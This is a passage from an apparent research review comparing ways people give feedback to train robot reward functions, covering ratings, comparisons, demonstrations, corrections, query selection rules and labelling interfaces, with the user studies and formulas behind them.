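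Both methods put the versions in almost the same order, but comparisons separated similar versions more clearly. The researchers measured this by dividing the difference between two versions' average results by the spread of people's answers. Comparisons did significantly better than ratings on this measure, though by less than an earlier study had suggested. The observers also said comparing was the easiest of the study's four methods.

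Comparing saved a smaller share of the time when there were more versions of an image. In half an hour, most people could judge two versions of an image 170 times by comparing and 65 times by rating. With 11 versions, the figures were 31 and 20. The number of ratings grows in proportion to the number of versions, but the number of possible pairs grows much faster. To reduce the number of comparisons, the researchers used a sorting algorithm that skipped pairs whose order it could infer from earlier answers. The design also slowed down the ratings, because people had to view each image for three seconds before rating it but could answer comparisons at once.

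In *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*, five radiologists and a trainee judged 50 abdominal scans that varied widely in quality. All six used both methods, so differences between groups can't explain the results. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.665 with five-point ratings and 0.785 with comparisons, though the margins of error overlap. Comparisons also improved agreement on a second set of scans that differed less in quality, where ratings had reached only 0.276. Higher agreement doesn't show that the judgments were more accurate, since all six people could make the same mistake.

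### "Good" or "bad" for simulated robots

The advantages of comparing may not carry over to robots. A person can take in two photographs at a glance, but has to watch two clips from beginning to end. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked people to label single clips as "good" or "bad" and fitted a reward model to the labels. Theirs is the only study in this report that had people train robots both ways, and ratings were quicker.

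Their method rescales the reward model's total for each clip so that the lowest total among the rated clips is 0 and the highest is 1. Write $\tilde R(A)$ for the rescaled total of clip $A$. With two classes, their formula for the probability that a person calls the clip good simplifies to

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\tilde R(A) - b)}},$$

where $k$ reflects how consistent the person is and $b$ is the boundary between bad and good. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with the boundary in place of the second clip, so in effect the person compares each clip with a standard in their head. If someone calls 30% of the clips good, the software sets $b$ so that 30% of the totals lie above it. A strict rater therefore gets a higher boundary than a lenient one. The method still depends on each rater keeping the same standard throughout, and the researchers name fatigue and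 wandering attention as open problems.

Unlike comparisons, ratings also let people say that both clips are bad, as someone could with the two knife clips in the earlier kitchen example. The rewards still have no fixed zero, but the boundary between good and bad shows which clips met the person's standard.

The study had 20 participants without specialist knowledge. Seven trained a simulated running robot called Cheetah, seven trained a simulated swimming robot, and six taught Hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons, in random order with a ten-minute break between them. The clips lasted one to two seconds.

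**Time per answer.** People gave about 14.0 ratings a minute (one every 4.3 seconds) and 8.7 comparisons a minute (one every 6.9 seconds). With Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, which the researchers attribute mainly to pairs that looked very similar. Because each comparison involves two clips, people still got through more clips a minute when comparing (about 17) than when rating (14).

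In questionnaires, participants described comparing as more demanding and difficult than giving numeric ratings, and said it left them more insecure and discouraged. They also thought they had done the task better with ratings. Yet overall they liked the two methods equally, and one person preferred comparing because it was more of a challenge.

**Quality of the robot.** Ratings produced similar or better results for Cheetah and the swimming robot. Ratings did clearly better among the three most successful participants for each robot, but this is weak evidence because the researchers picked out the best cases afterwards. One of the researchers also trained both robots and got better results with ratings, in a single run of each. Hopper learned to backflip from both comparisons and ratings. The researchers thought the backflip from ratings was closer to what they wanted, but this was their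 own opinion of the best videos.

White and colleagues did not measure how often individual answers were wrong, which affects how much the extra speed of ratings helps. Suppose the two possible answers to each question are equally likely beforehand. If 10% of comparisons are wrong, each supplies about 0.53 bits, so 8.7 comparisons a minute supply about 4.6 bits. Ratings, at 14.0 a minute, would supply more only if fewer than about 18% were wrong. A difference in error rates of that size is possible, since the gap between comparing and scoring was 11 percentage points in the circle task of Shah and colleagues.

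The result may also be specific to this design. Pressing one of two buttons is far less work than estimating a distance in miles, which could explain why ratings were faster here and slower in the crowdsourcing tasks. More classes would give the software more information but take the rater more effort. When one of the researchers rated Cheetah on scales of two to eight classes, three to seven worked better than two or eight. Comparisons can also be faster than they were here. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, which is close to the time per rating in this experiment. Software that avoided nearly identical pairs might remove much of the difference in speed.

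### Scoring a whole attempt

A short clip may end before the consequences of the robot's actions are visible, so another option is to score whole trajectories. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a scale from 0 to 10. Their software converts the scores into comparisons and fits the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. It can form 44,850 pairs from 300 scored trajectories, whereas 300 direct comparisons provide only 300 pairs, but one badly judged score affects 299 pairs.

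To limit the damage from mistakes, the software treats a larger gap between scores as stronger evidence that the higher-scoring trajectory is better. It assigns that a probability of 94% for a one-point gap and 99.5% for an eight-point gap. The scoring screen also shows four earlier trajectories with their scores. Two have a similar predicted reward to the new trajectory, and two follow a similar path. The rater can use them as reference points and revise their scores at any time, so in practice the rater is partly comparing trajectories.

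Liu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated walking or running robots and two simulated arm tasks. It did as well as or better than PEBBLE, a leading method for learning from comparisons, even though PEBBLE received more than three times as many answers. Both methods used simulated teachers that made no mistakes. The difference in human work would be smaller than the difference in the number of answers, because each score covered a whole trajectory, usually 300 steps, while each comparison covered two clips of 50 steps. Three comparisons involve watching as much behaviour as one 300-step score.

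When the researchers added random errors to the simulated scores, performance fell slightly. In a small trial with real users, about 300 scores were enough to train a simulated arm to press a button. The researchers did not record how long the scoring took or how hard people found it, and nobody in the trial gave comparisons.

### Scoring progress

Ratings can be more consistent if the question gives people something definite to judge. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, asked people what percentage of a task a robot had completed, and compared these answers with ordinary quality scores on the same 0 to 100 scale. Progress has natural reference points, since 0 is the untouched task and 100 is the finished one.

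In an online study of simple tasks, 20 people judged progress and another 20 judged quality. They took about 22 and 23 minutes on average, and neither the times nor the reported workload differed significantly. The groups were too small for this to show that the two kinds of judgment are equally demanding.

Another 36 people, again in two groups, watched five recordings of a robot arm making tea. They gave these average answers at the end of each recording:

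| What the robot did | Progress | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Made no mistakes | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Tried to stir without the stirrer, then went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| Tried to stir without the stirrer and carried on | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| Dropped the cup at the beginning and failed | 23.4 | 91.0 |

A failed attempt received a quality score of 91.0, apparently because people scored the robot's latest movements, which were fine, rather than the whole attempt. Software that treated this score as an overall rating would wrongly learn that the attempt was good. Much of the apparent noise in ratings may come from questions that people can interpret in more than one way.

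The researchers then set up a robot arm in a university lobby and asked 40 passers-by to steer it to add a topping to ice cream. Each person watched a replay of their own attempt and rated both progress and quality at ten points during it. The standard deviation between people averaged 11.6 for progress and 25.5 for quality, although each person was judging a different attempt. Yu and colleagues did not ask for comparisons or train a robot on the answers, so their results concern how consistent ratings are, not which method teaches a robot better.

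Progress scores are consistent partly because they leave out how the robot did the task. Dropping the cup onto the table lowered the average quality score by 32 points but the progress score by less than 3. Training a robot on progress alone would therefore do little to teach it to put the cup down gently. Torne and colleagues trained their arm only on success and failure, and it similarly dropped plates.

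## User studies that set comparisons against demonstrations

Demonstrations go wrong because people often can't make the robot do what they intend, and because they don't always want a robot to act the way they do.

People have trouble controlling robots largely because of the equipment. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, point out that remote controls for robots are imprecise and often control fewer movements than the robot can make. A person who knows exactly where a cup should go may still move the arm there by a jerky, roundabout route, because they have to turn one smooth movement into a series of key presses.

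Better controls don't ensure that a demonstration shows what the person wants the robot to do. One reason is that people can't attend to everything at once. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to carry a knife across a cluttered kitchen, who may steer well clear of the hot stove but fail to keep the knife away from everyone in the room. People may also want a robot to behave differently from the way they behave themselves, and the clearest evidence for this comes from driving.

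### How people drive and how they want to be driven

Engineers who train self-driving cars on demonstrations usually assume that owners want their cars to copy their own driving. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 15 students in a simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile route with a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. On a later day, they returned as passengers and rode through some of the same traffic situations in four cars. One car replayed the student's own driving and one replayed another student's. The other two followed driving styles the researchers had recorded, one aggressive and one defensive.

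The students didn't know that one of the cars was copying them. In a pilot, some people had recognised their own driving from quirks of the simulator, such as stopping early because the brake was tight, so the researchers adjusted the controls, changed the scenery, reordered the situations and smoothed out the steering. The students rated each ride on several scales, including how much they would like to use that style and how closely it resembled their own. The researchers assessed how defensive each style was using measures such as the gap to the car in front and the speed in turns.

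On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). But in each situation, between 80% and 93% of them preferred the car that they thought drove most like them, and between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own driving. In terms of defensiveness, the style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they believed was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style. While watching a replay of their own driving, one student complained that the car left a lot of room, "more than I would have probably".

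Inverse reinforcement learning from these students' driving would tend to produce cars that are too aggressive for them. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because the recordings are already accurate. Asking the students to drive as they would like to be driven might not help either, since most of them seem to believe they already do. Having them judge rides as passengers avoids both problems. However, the students gave ratings, so the result supports learning from people's judgements over imitating their driving, but it doesn't favour comparisons in particular.

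The p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the analysis counted each student's choices in four situations as separate data points. The difference was significant in only two of the four. In one lane-changing situation, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. Students could also choose only among the styles offered. In the two situations with a clear effect, the defensive car was far more cautious than most of the students, so someone who wanted slightly more caution may have had to accept a lot more.

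The simulator also limited the study. The seat didn't move, so the students couldn't feel speed or braking. Nobody could get hurt, which may change how people drive and what they accept as passengers. A single session can't show whether someone would still like a cautious car after months of commuting in it.

Later studies had similar results. In the simulator study *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), some people preferred their own style, but most preferred a passive one that adjusted to oncoming traffic. Only 47% clearly noticed the differences between the styles, which is consistent with the idea that people want what they believe to be their own driving. Researchers at Florida Atlantic University asked 352 people how they drive and how they would want a self-driving car to drive. Most wanted it to drive as they do, but less aggressively,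 according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *What driving behavior passengers want from self driving cars*. These answers describe expectations, since the survey didn't include a ride.

### Five demonstrations, or one demonstration and 15 comparisons

Palan and colleagues ran the most direct test on a physical robot, and Bıyık and colleagues report it again in their longer paper. Fifteen people, six of them with some robotics experience, taught a Fetch robot with a seven-jointed arm to move its hand as close as possible to a target while avoiding a block and staying low over the table.

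Each participant used two systems, in balanced order. With one, they gave five demonstrations by steering the robot's hand from a keyboard, and inverse reinforcement learning inferred a reward function from them. With the other, they gave one demonstration and then answered 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these numbers so that a simulated person would teach the robot about equally well either way. Software then trained a policy on each reward function, and the participants watched the real robot make three attempts in a scene slightly different from the one used for teaching.

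Participants thought the robot trained with comparisons did the task better, and they would rather use that system in future (p = 0.0201 for both questions). Many had struggled with the keyboard, and one wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot." Even so, they did not rate the system with comparisons as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for the software to generate each question, or about 11 minutes for 15 questions. Another participant found it "tricky" to tell what the questions were asking, and wanted the system to point out, for example, which path avoided the block better.

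The waits came from slow computation, and the unclear questions came from a selection method that picks pairs whose answer the software can't predict, even if the person can't tell the two options apart. Neither complaint is therefore about choosing between two clips as such. Bıyık and colleagues later developed a selection method that takes account of how easily a person can answer.

The robot trained only on demonstrations did surprisingly badly and often never reached for the target. The software had given too much weight to avoiding the block. In one test scene the block was closer to the robot than during teaching, so the penalty for passing the block outweighed the reward for reaching the target. The researchers expect that more varied teaching scenes and a better list of features would correct this.

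This study is good evidence that replacing some demonstrations with comparisons can improve a robot when the controls are poor. It does not show that comparisons work better on their own, because the preferred system also began with a demonstration. Participants answered the questionnaire after seeing what each robot had learned, so their wish to use the system again may come more from the results than from the experience of teaching.

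### What one demonstration saves

A single demonstration can replace many comparisons. In tests with simulated people, Bıyık and colleagues found that one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons estimated the true reward function as closely as 30 comparisons alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for a simulated version of the Fetch task.

Their software starts with a list of features, such as distance from the block, and has to learn how much weight the person gives each of them. Write $w$ for the weights and $\Phi(\xi)$ for the feature totals over a trajectory $\xi$. After demonstrations $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$, the probability of each possible set of weights is

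$$P(w \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto P(w)\,\exp\left(\beta_D\, w \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Phi(\xi_i)\right),$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability before any teaching and $\beta_D$ is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations. Each answer to a comparison then multiplies this by the Bradley-Terry probability of that answer. The demonstrations rule out most of the possible weights quickly, and the comparisons settle the details.

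Each extra demonstration increases the software's confidence in a reward function, even if the demonstration is poor. Suppose the software has to choose between a right and a wrong reward function, and each poor demonstration is three times as likely under the wrong one. Starting from even odds, one poor demonstration makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of the wrong function, and three make them 27 to 1. If the software assumes that people answer correctly nine times out of ten, each correct answer to a well-chosen question shifts the odds by a factor of nine towards the right function. It then takes one correct answer to put the right function ahead after one poor demonstration, and two after three poor demonstrations.

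On the simulated Fetch, starting with three demonstrations did worse than starting with one, though still better than starting with none. The researchers attribute this to lower-quality demonstrations, since the arm is much harder to control than the car or the lander. They recommend a single demonstration as a reliable choice. A lower $\beta_D$ also limits the harm from poor demonstrations, but someone has to choose its value. Bıyık and colleagues used 0.02 in most of their experiments and 0.2 in one where the demonstrations contained no human error.

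As another safeguard, Palan and colleagues tried keeping the demonstration among the options. The person ranks it against two new trajectories, and the winner replaces it in the next question, so at least one option is always reasonable. With a poor demonstration of the driving task, the software learned as much from 10 of these questions as from well over 25 without the safeguard. The benefit was smaller when the demonstration was good. These results come from simulations, and the participants in the Fetch study did not use this version.

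### Why demonstrations come first

The argument for collecting demonstrations before comparisons is that software chooses which comparisons to ask, and it can choose better once it has seen a demonstration. If someone has just steered the arm straight to the target, the software has little reason to ask whether the target matters and can ask about the distance from the block instead. A person decides what to demonstrate regardless of what the robot already knows, so a demonstration supplies the same information whether it comes early or late.

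Write $D$ for the demonstrations, $q^*$ for the answer to a question chosen after seeing them, and $\tilde q$ for the answer to a question chosen without them. If $I$ measures information about the weights, then

$$I(w; D) + I(w; q^* \mid D) \;\geq\; I(w; D) + I(w; \tilde q \mid D).$$

The first term is the same on both sides. The second term can't be smaller on the left, because software given the demonstrations could still ask the question it would have asked without them.

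This is certain for one question but less certain over a series, because the software plans only one question ahead. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is not guaranteed to come close to the best possible series, so they also tested the order in simulation, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons on four tasks. Taking the demonstration first was consistently better, but only slightly. Leaving it out did far more harm than taking it later, especially when there were few answers.

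The inequality also assumes that the software interprets demonstrations correctly. If the person neglected something while demonstrating, the software starts with a wrong estimate of their preferences and uses its early questions to correct it. Merker and colleagues therefore look for features that vary a lot across the demonstrations, which suggests that the person wasn't attending to them. Their software discards what the demonstrations seemed to show about those features, keeps the rest, and focuses its questions on those features. In simulation, this produced 13.0% more reward after five questions than the standard combination of demonstrations and comparisons.

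It also produced significantly better reward functions in a study where 12 people taught a simulated arm to carry coffee. But the researchers supplied the initial demonstrations and told the software which feature those demonstrations neglected. A real system would have to identify that feature itself, and mistakes in doing so would carry over into the questions.

### Adding corrections

A person near a robot can also take hold of it while it is moving and fix part of the motion, which is called a correction. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, convert demonstrations and corrections into comparisons, the form that preferences already take. Their software makes slightly distorted copies of each demonstration and trains a reward model to score the original above the copies. The model is also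 trained to score a corrected movement above both the robot's original movement and distorted copies of the correction.

Fifteen people, in three groups of five, taught a real robot arm. One group taught it to carry a cup close to the table, one to keep its distance from the user, and one to scoop and pour. Everyone tried four methods and gave each six inputs. The combined method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. Two other methods received six demonstrations each, and the last received two demonstrations and four comparisons.

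The combined method came closest to the intended behaviour on all three tasks, although its lead over one of the demonstration methods was significant only on the task of keeping a distance. Participants also rated it the best learner but, as in the Fetch study, did not find it significantly easier to give feedback to. They preferred it to two of the other methods, but those two took more than 15 minutes rather than about 10, and Mehta and Losey acknowledge that this may have influenced the answers.

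The four methods also used different learning algorithms, so the user study can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the algorithm. A simulation in the same paper kept the algorithm fixed and varied only the six inputs. A mixture of demonstrations, corrections and comparisons did best. Corrections alone did better than demonstrations combined with comparisons, and Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing. A simulated person gave each correction after seeing what the robot had learned so far, but gave all the demonstrations before the robot had learned anything.

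### The burden depends on the controls

How hard it is to demonstrate varies a great deal with the interface. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, had eight people demonstrate three tasks in each of three ways. In kinesthetic teaching, the person takes hold of the arm and moves it. The alternatives were a joystick controller and hand gestures tracked by a sensor. The robot then replayed each recording several times, with these results:

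| Task and measure | Kinesthetic | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a peg in a bowl: successful replays | 88.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| Touching a point with a probe: successful replays | 83.0% | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| Wrapping a cable: successful replays | 58.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% |
| Peg: time to demonstrate | 17.4 s | 26.1 s | 38.2 s |
| Probe: time to demonstrate | 19.5 s | 39.2 s | 41.6 s |
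| Cable: time to demonstrate | 24.0 s | 65.3 s | 74.8 s |

The joystick worked very well for the peg task, which mostly involved moving straight down and gripping. It was much slower when people had to turn the gripper precisely. On a scale from 1 to 7, mental demand averaged 1.7 for kinesthetic teaching, 3.9 for the joystick and 3.7 for gestures. All participants found kinesthetic teaching easiest, but two preferred gestures for future use. Most failed replays came from faults such as a slipping grip or a misaligned probe. Fewer came from misunderstanding the goal, so these people generally knew what they wanted but had trouble carrying it out.

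*How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) compared moving the arm by hand, known as kinesthetic teaching, with using a virtual-reality controller or a 3D mouse. The 12 participants found kinesthetic teaching less mentally demanding and less frustrating, but more physically demanding. Most chose remote control when asked how they would collect a large set of demonstrations. Kinesthetic teaching also did not give the best results when the robot had to press down on a sanitiser pump, because the recording captured the arm's positions but not the force of the push.

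The keyboard in the Fetch study was therefore a weak baseline for comparisons. Merker and colleagues provide a harder test, setting workload scores from their comparison study against those from an earlier study of kinesthetic demonstrations. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.205), and without physical demand the scores were nearly equal, at 20.1 and 22.7. The groups were separate and had only 12 people each, so the analysis could have missed a moderate difference. The comparison scores also came from a version that told people which feature to look at, and this guidance significantly reduced workload in the same study.

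These scores are from a session with a few dozen questions. In a later overview, *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık warns that comparisons may take many more rounds than demonstrations, which is itself impractical for ordinary users.

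## Experiments on how the question is put

The confusing questions in the Fetch study came from the rule used to pick the pairs of clips. How easy a comparison is, and how often people get it wrong, depends on the clips shown and the answers allowed.

### Choosing which pair to show

In active querying, the software keeps a set of candidate reward functions, each with a probability, and looks for the pair of clips for which the person's answer should narrow the set most. For a candidate $w$, $P(A \mid w)$ is the probability that a person with those preferences picks clip $A$. The average of $P(A \mid w)$ over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, is $\bar P(A)$, the software's predicted probability that the person will pick $A$.

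One popular rule is volume removal. After an answer, the software multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that answer under that candidate. The total then falls below 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. Before the person answers, its expected size is

$$V = \bar P(A)\,[1 - \bar P(A)] + \bar P(B)\,[1 - \bar P(B)] = 1 - \bar P(A)^2 - \bar P(B)^2.$$

This reaches its maximum of one half when the software considers both answers equally likely. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove that showing the same clip twice achieves the maximum. The person can only guess, so every candidate's probability halves. That removes half the volume, but the candidates' relative probabilities stay the same, so the robot learns nothing. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best pair is imperfect and tends to settle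 on another pair.

They propose information gain instead:

$$I = H\big(\bar P(A)\big) - \sum_w P(w)\, H\big(P(A \mid w)\big).$$

Here $H(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an answer that has probability $p$. The first term is the uncertainty in the software's prediction of the person's answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty when choosing, averaged over the candidates. Two identical clips score 1 − 1 = 0, the lowest possible value.

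Suppose a robot has to carry a plate past a hot stove, and the software assigns equal probability to the person caring mainly about distance from the stove or mainly about speed. The easy pair below shows a slow, wide detour ($A$) and a fast path over the stove ($B$). The hard pair shows two nearly identical detours.

| | Easy pair | Hard pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing A, if distance matters | 0.95 | 0.52 |
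| Chance of choosing A, if speed matters | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Software's forecast for A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Volume removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Software's uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Person's uncertainty | 0.286 bits | 0.999 bits |
| Information gain | 0.714 bits | 0.001 bits |

Volume removal rates the two pairs as equally good, while information gain rates the easy one about 600 times higher. If the person picks $A$ from the easy pair, the probability that they care mainly about distance rises from 50% to 95%. With the hard pair it rises to 52%.

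Both rules take about the same amount of computing. The 2019 paper also includes a proof that choosing questions by information gain comes close to the best possible series of questions, but Bıyık and colleagues withdrew that guarantee in their longer 2020 paper.

### How people found the questions

Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules on 15 people in two simulations, one of a car and one of a robot tossing an object into baskets, and on 12 people with a real Fetch arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. After each question, they rated how easy it was to choose, on a scale from 1 to 7, and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

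People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart. Information gain produced significantly fewer in the two simulations, but not with the Fetch arm. After each simulation, participants watched two movements, one from each reward function learned from their answers, and preferred the movement based on the information-gain questions (p < 0.05).

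This is good evidence about how easy the questions felt, but it doesn't show how often people answered wrongly, because only the participants knew what they preferred. To measure mistakes, the researchers used simulated teachers with 100 different reward functions. The teachers made fewer mistakes on information-gain questions than on volume-removal questions, but only slightly fewer than on pairs picked at random. Some of the advantage over volume removal was built into the simulation, because the teachers' mistakes followed the same formula that the software used to predict which questions would be hard.

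That formula counts a pair as easy whenever the rewards are far apart, but people also have to notice the difference. The difference between a knife passing 1 centimetre and 2 centimetres from someone's hand may matter a great deal and still be almost invisible in a video.

### Letting people answer "about equal"

A person who sees no difference between two clips has to guess if the only answers are $A$ and $B$. Instead of splitting a tie into two half votes, as Christiano and colleagues did, Bıyık and colleagues treat "about equal" as a third answer with its own probability. They add a number $\delta$, the smallest difference in reward that a person can perceive:

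$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta - (R(A) - R(B))}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B),$$

where $P(B)$ has the same form as $P(A)$ with the clips swapped. At $\delta = 0$ nobody ever answers "about equal", and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

When the rewards of two clips differ by 1, someone who has to choose picks the worse clip 27% of the time. With the third option and $\delta = 1$, they pick the better clip 50% of the time, "about equal" 38% and the worse clip 12%. The option removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones, so mistakes fall from 27% to 19% of the answers that name a clip.

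In the simulations, the "about equal" option consistently reduced wrong answers and helped the robot learn faster under both selection rules. It also fixed the worst fault of volume removal, because two identical clips no longer get the highest score. To test whether the benefit came only from avoiding mistakes, the researchers had the software discard every "about equal" answer. This slowed learning in three of the four tasks, so the software also learns from these answers that two rewards are close. The option still helped when the software had to estimate each teacher's $\delta$. However, participants in the user study always had to choose a clip, so these results concern only simulated teachers.

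### Asking how much better

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, had people show how strongly they preferred one clip by using a slider that ran from −1, a strong preference for one clip, to 1, a strong preference for the other. Their model assumes that people move the slider in proportion to the difference in reward, up to a point where they push it all the way. That point varies from person to person, so the software estimates it along with the reward function. If everyone answered without error, a plain choice would rule out candidate reward functions that put the two clips in the wrong order. A slider position of 0.4 would also rule out those that ordered the clips correctly but got the difference in reward wrong.

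The researchers ran two online studies in which people taught a Fetch robot how to serve a drink. The first, with 18 people, used randomly chosen pairs, and the second, with 14, used pairs chosen by information gain. Each person answered ten questions with the slider and ten with a three-way choice that included "about equal". The first group also answered ten slider questions chosen by information gain. The reward functions learned from the slider predicted people's answers to ten further slider questions better than those learned from the three-way choice (p < 0.001 in both studies).

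People nevertheless found the slider slightly harder to use than the three-way choice (p < 0.01) and no more expressive. Their ratings of the robot's final movements also didn't differ significantly between the two methods. The task had only 120 possible movements, so a more accurate reward function may often have led to a movement no better than a less accurate function would have.

Slider answers were also noisy. The researchers used pilot trials to set the standard deviation of people's errors at 0.35, on a scale 2 units long. With errors that large, someone whose true answer is 0.4 would put the slider on the wrong side of zero about one time in ten. A robot needs to know the size of a preference when weighing risks. A slider reveals more about that size than a choice does, but a single answer gives only a rough idea of it.

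### Asking why

A person who prefers one drive to another may be thinking of its speed, its position in the lane or the gap to the next car. A comparison alone doesn't show which, so the software has to infer it. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) also asked people after each comparison which feature was most responsible for their preference. They assumed that people would usually name the feature that contributed most to the difference in reward. A feature's contribution is the size of its difference between the two drives multiplied by its importance to the person.

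Ten students taught a simulated car in both ways, with 20 questions each. They then compared the two resulting driving styles in ten new situations and chose the one learned with feature questions 74% of the time. Both methods used the same number of comparisons, but the feature questions took extra work. The researchers didn't test whether putting that effort into more comparisons would have worked as well.

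In a small pilot, people also answered comparisons more accurately when a feature question came with them. Their estimated rationality coefficient was 5.65, against 1.6 for comparisons alone. For two clips whose rewards differ by 0.5, this means they would pick the worse one about 6% of the time with a feature question and 31% without. The students in the main study thought that explaining their choices had made them better at comparing. A simpler explanation, which Basu and colleagues also raise, is that the pairs shown with feature questions were easier to judge because the software chose pairs that differed in only a few features.

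The researchers also let people answer "I don't know" to the feature question. In simulation, this raised the probability that the software assigned to the true reward function after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016. But when the software accounted for possible "I don't know" answers while choosing pairs, the probability dropped to 0.003. The researchers suspect that volume removal, the method they used to choose pairs, worked badly with this more realistic model of people.

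Feature questions require a list of features that people can understand. The freeform method of Torne and colleagues instead lets people name their own. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) kept a fixed list but let people give their reasons in ordinary language. Participants compared pairs of mushrooms rather than robots. Besides choosing the better mushroom, they could say which one had the better colour or shape, and describe what had mattered to them. The software treated any features they left out as irrelevant. It made extra labelled pairs by swapping the values of those features between the two mushrooms and keeping the person's answer. With five unmentioned features there are 31 possible swaps, so one explained answer can become 32 labels. People reported no significant increase in effort compared with plain comparisons.

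This shortcut is risky when people have implicit preferences. A host might choose a clip because the robot's arm went round a guest, but say it was because the robot was quicker. The software would then create many labels in which the distance from the guest makes no difference. Researchers can also use people's reasons to correct a reward model that has learned the wrong thing, but that too depends on people knowing their reasons.

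Words can also replace the second clip. Someone who watches one movement and says "further from the stove" is comparing it with a movement they imagined and naming the feature they want changed.

### Helping people see the difference

Before designing a new labelling system, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (*FARPLS*, 2024) watched 12 people compare 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans, then interviewed them. People missed details, such as a slight collision between a can and the table, and changed their standards as they went. One participant first treated a knocked-over can as a serious fault, but cared less about it after seeing the robot pick up a fallen can. Several grew tired or bored, and one called the task "incredibly tedious".

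The system first shows pairs that differ widely, so that people see the range of behaviour before they settle on their criteria. Buttons let people jump to important moments such as collisions, and charts show where a movement is unusual, for instance in its speed or gripper force. The system occasionally repeats an earlier pair and suggests a break if the person's answer has changed.

The researchers gave 21 people this system and another 21 a plain display of two videos. Everyone labelled 105 different pairs and 10 repeats:

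| | Plain display | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs with the same answer | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |

The differences in consistency and time were significant, but the differences in mental demand and confidence were not. If people make mistakes independently each time and ties are rare, 79% agreement implies that about 12% of answers are mistakes, and 89% agreement implies about 6%. People using the plain display were almost as confident despite being less consistent, so asking labellers how sure they are won't reliably reveal poor labels.

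Greater consistency doesn't prove that the labels were closer to what people wanted. A chart that draws attention to speed may lead someone to judge by speed both times, even if they wouldn't otherwise have cared about it. Each pair also took about 16 seconds to label, compared with 12 on the plain display, so people using the plain display could have labelled 39% more pairs in the same time.

### Comparing more than two

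*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets people compare groups of clips. The software arranges all the clips in a circular chart, with similar ones together. The person selects two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. From a group of five clips and a group of eight, the software makes eight labelled pairs. It could make 40, but the researchers found that using every possible pair often left the robot stuck with mediocre behaviour.

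Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary one to train Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, for 21 minutes each. They were instructed to favour movement to the right and break ties by height, so the researchers could check their answers against a known reward. The group interface produced 86.7% more labels, and 10.8% of its labels were wrong, compared with 12.8% for single pairs. The researchers report no significance test for this small difference. Each group comparison produces several labels from a single judgment, so one mistake can affect them all.

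Hopper's average reward was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but with ten people this difference wasn't significant. Participants found the group interface more useful and more efficient, but also harder to use. One participant who did very well with both interfaces said single pairs were "less cognitively demanding".

People can also rank several options. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, studied how software can help people make choices with several aims, such as choosing a job. In their pairwise version, the winner of each comparison is compared with the next option. If the first of four jobs is the best, three answers show that it beats the other three, but not how those three rank. In the ranking version, the person adds each new job to a ranked list, so all four end up in order.

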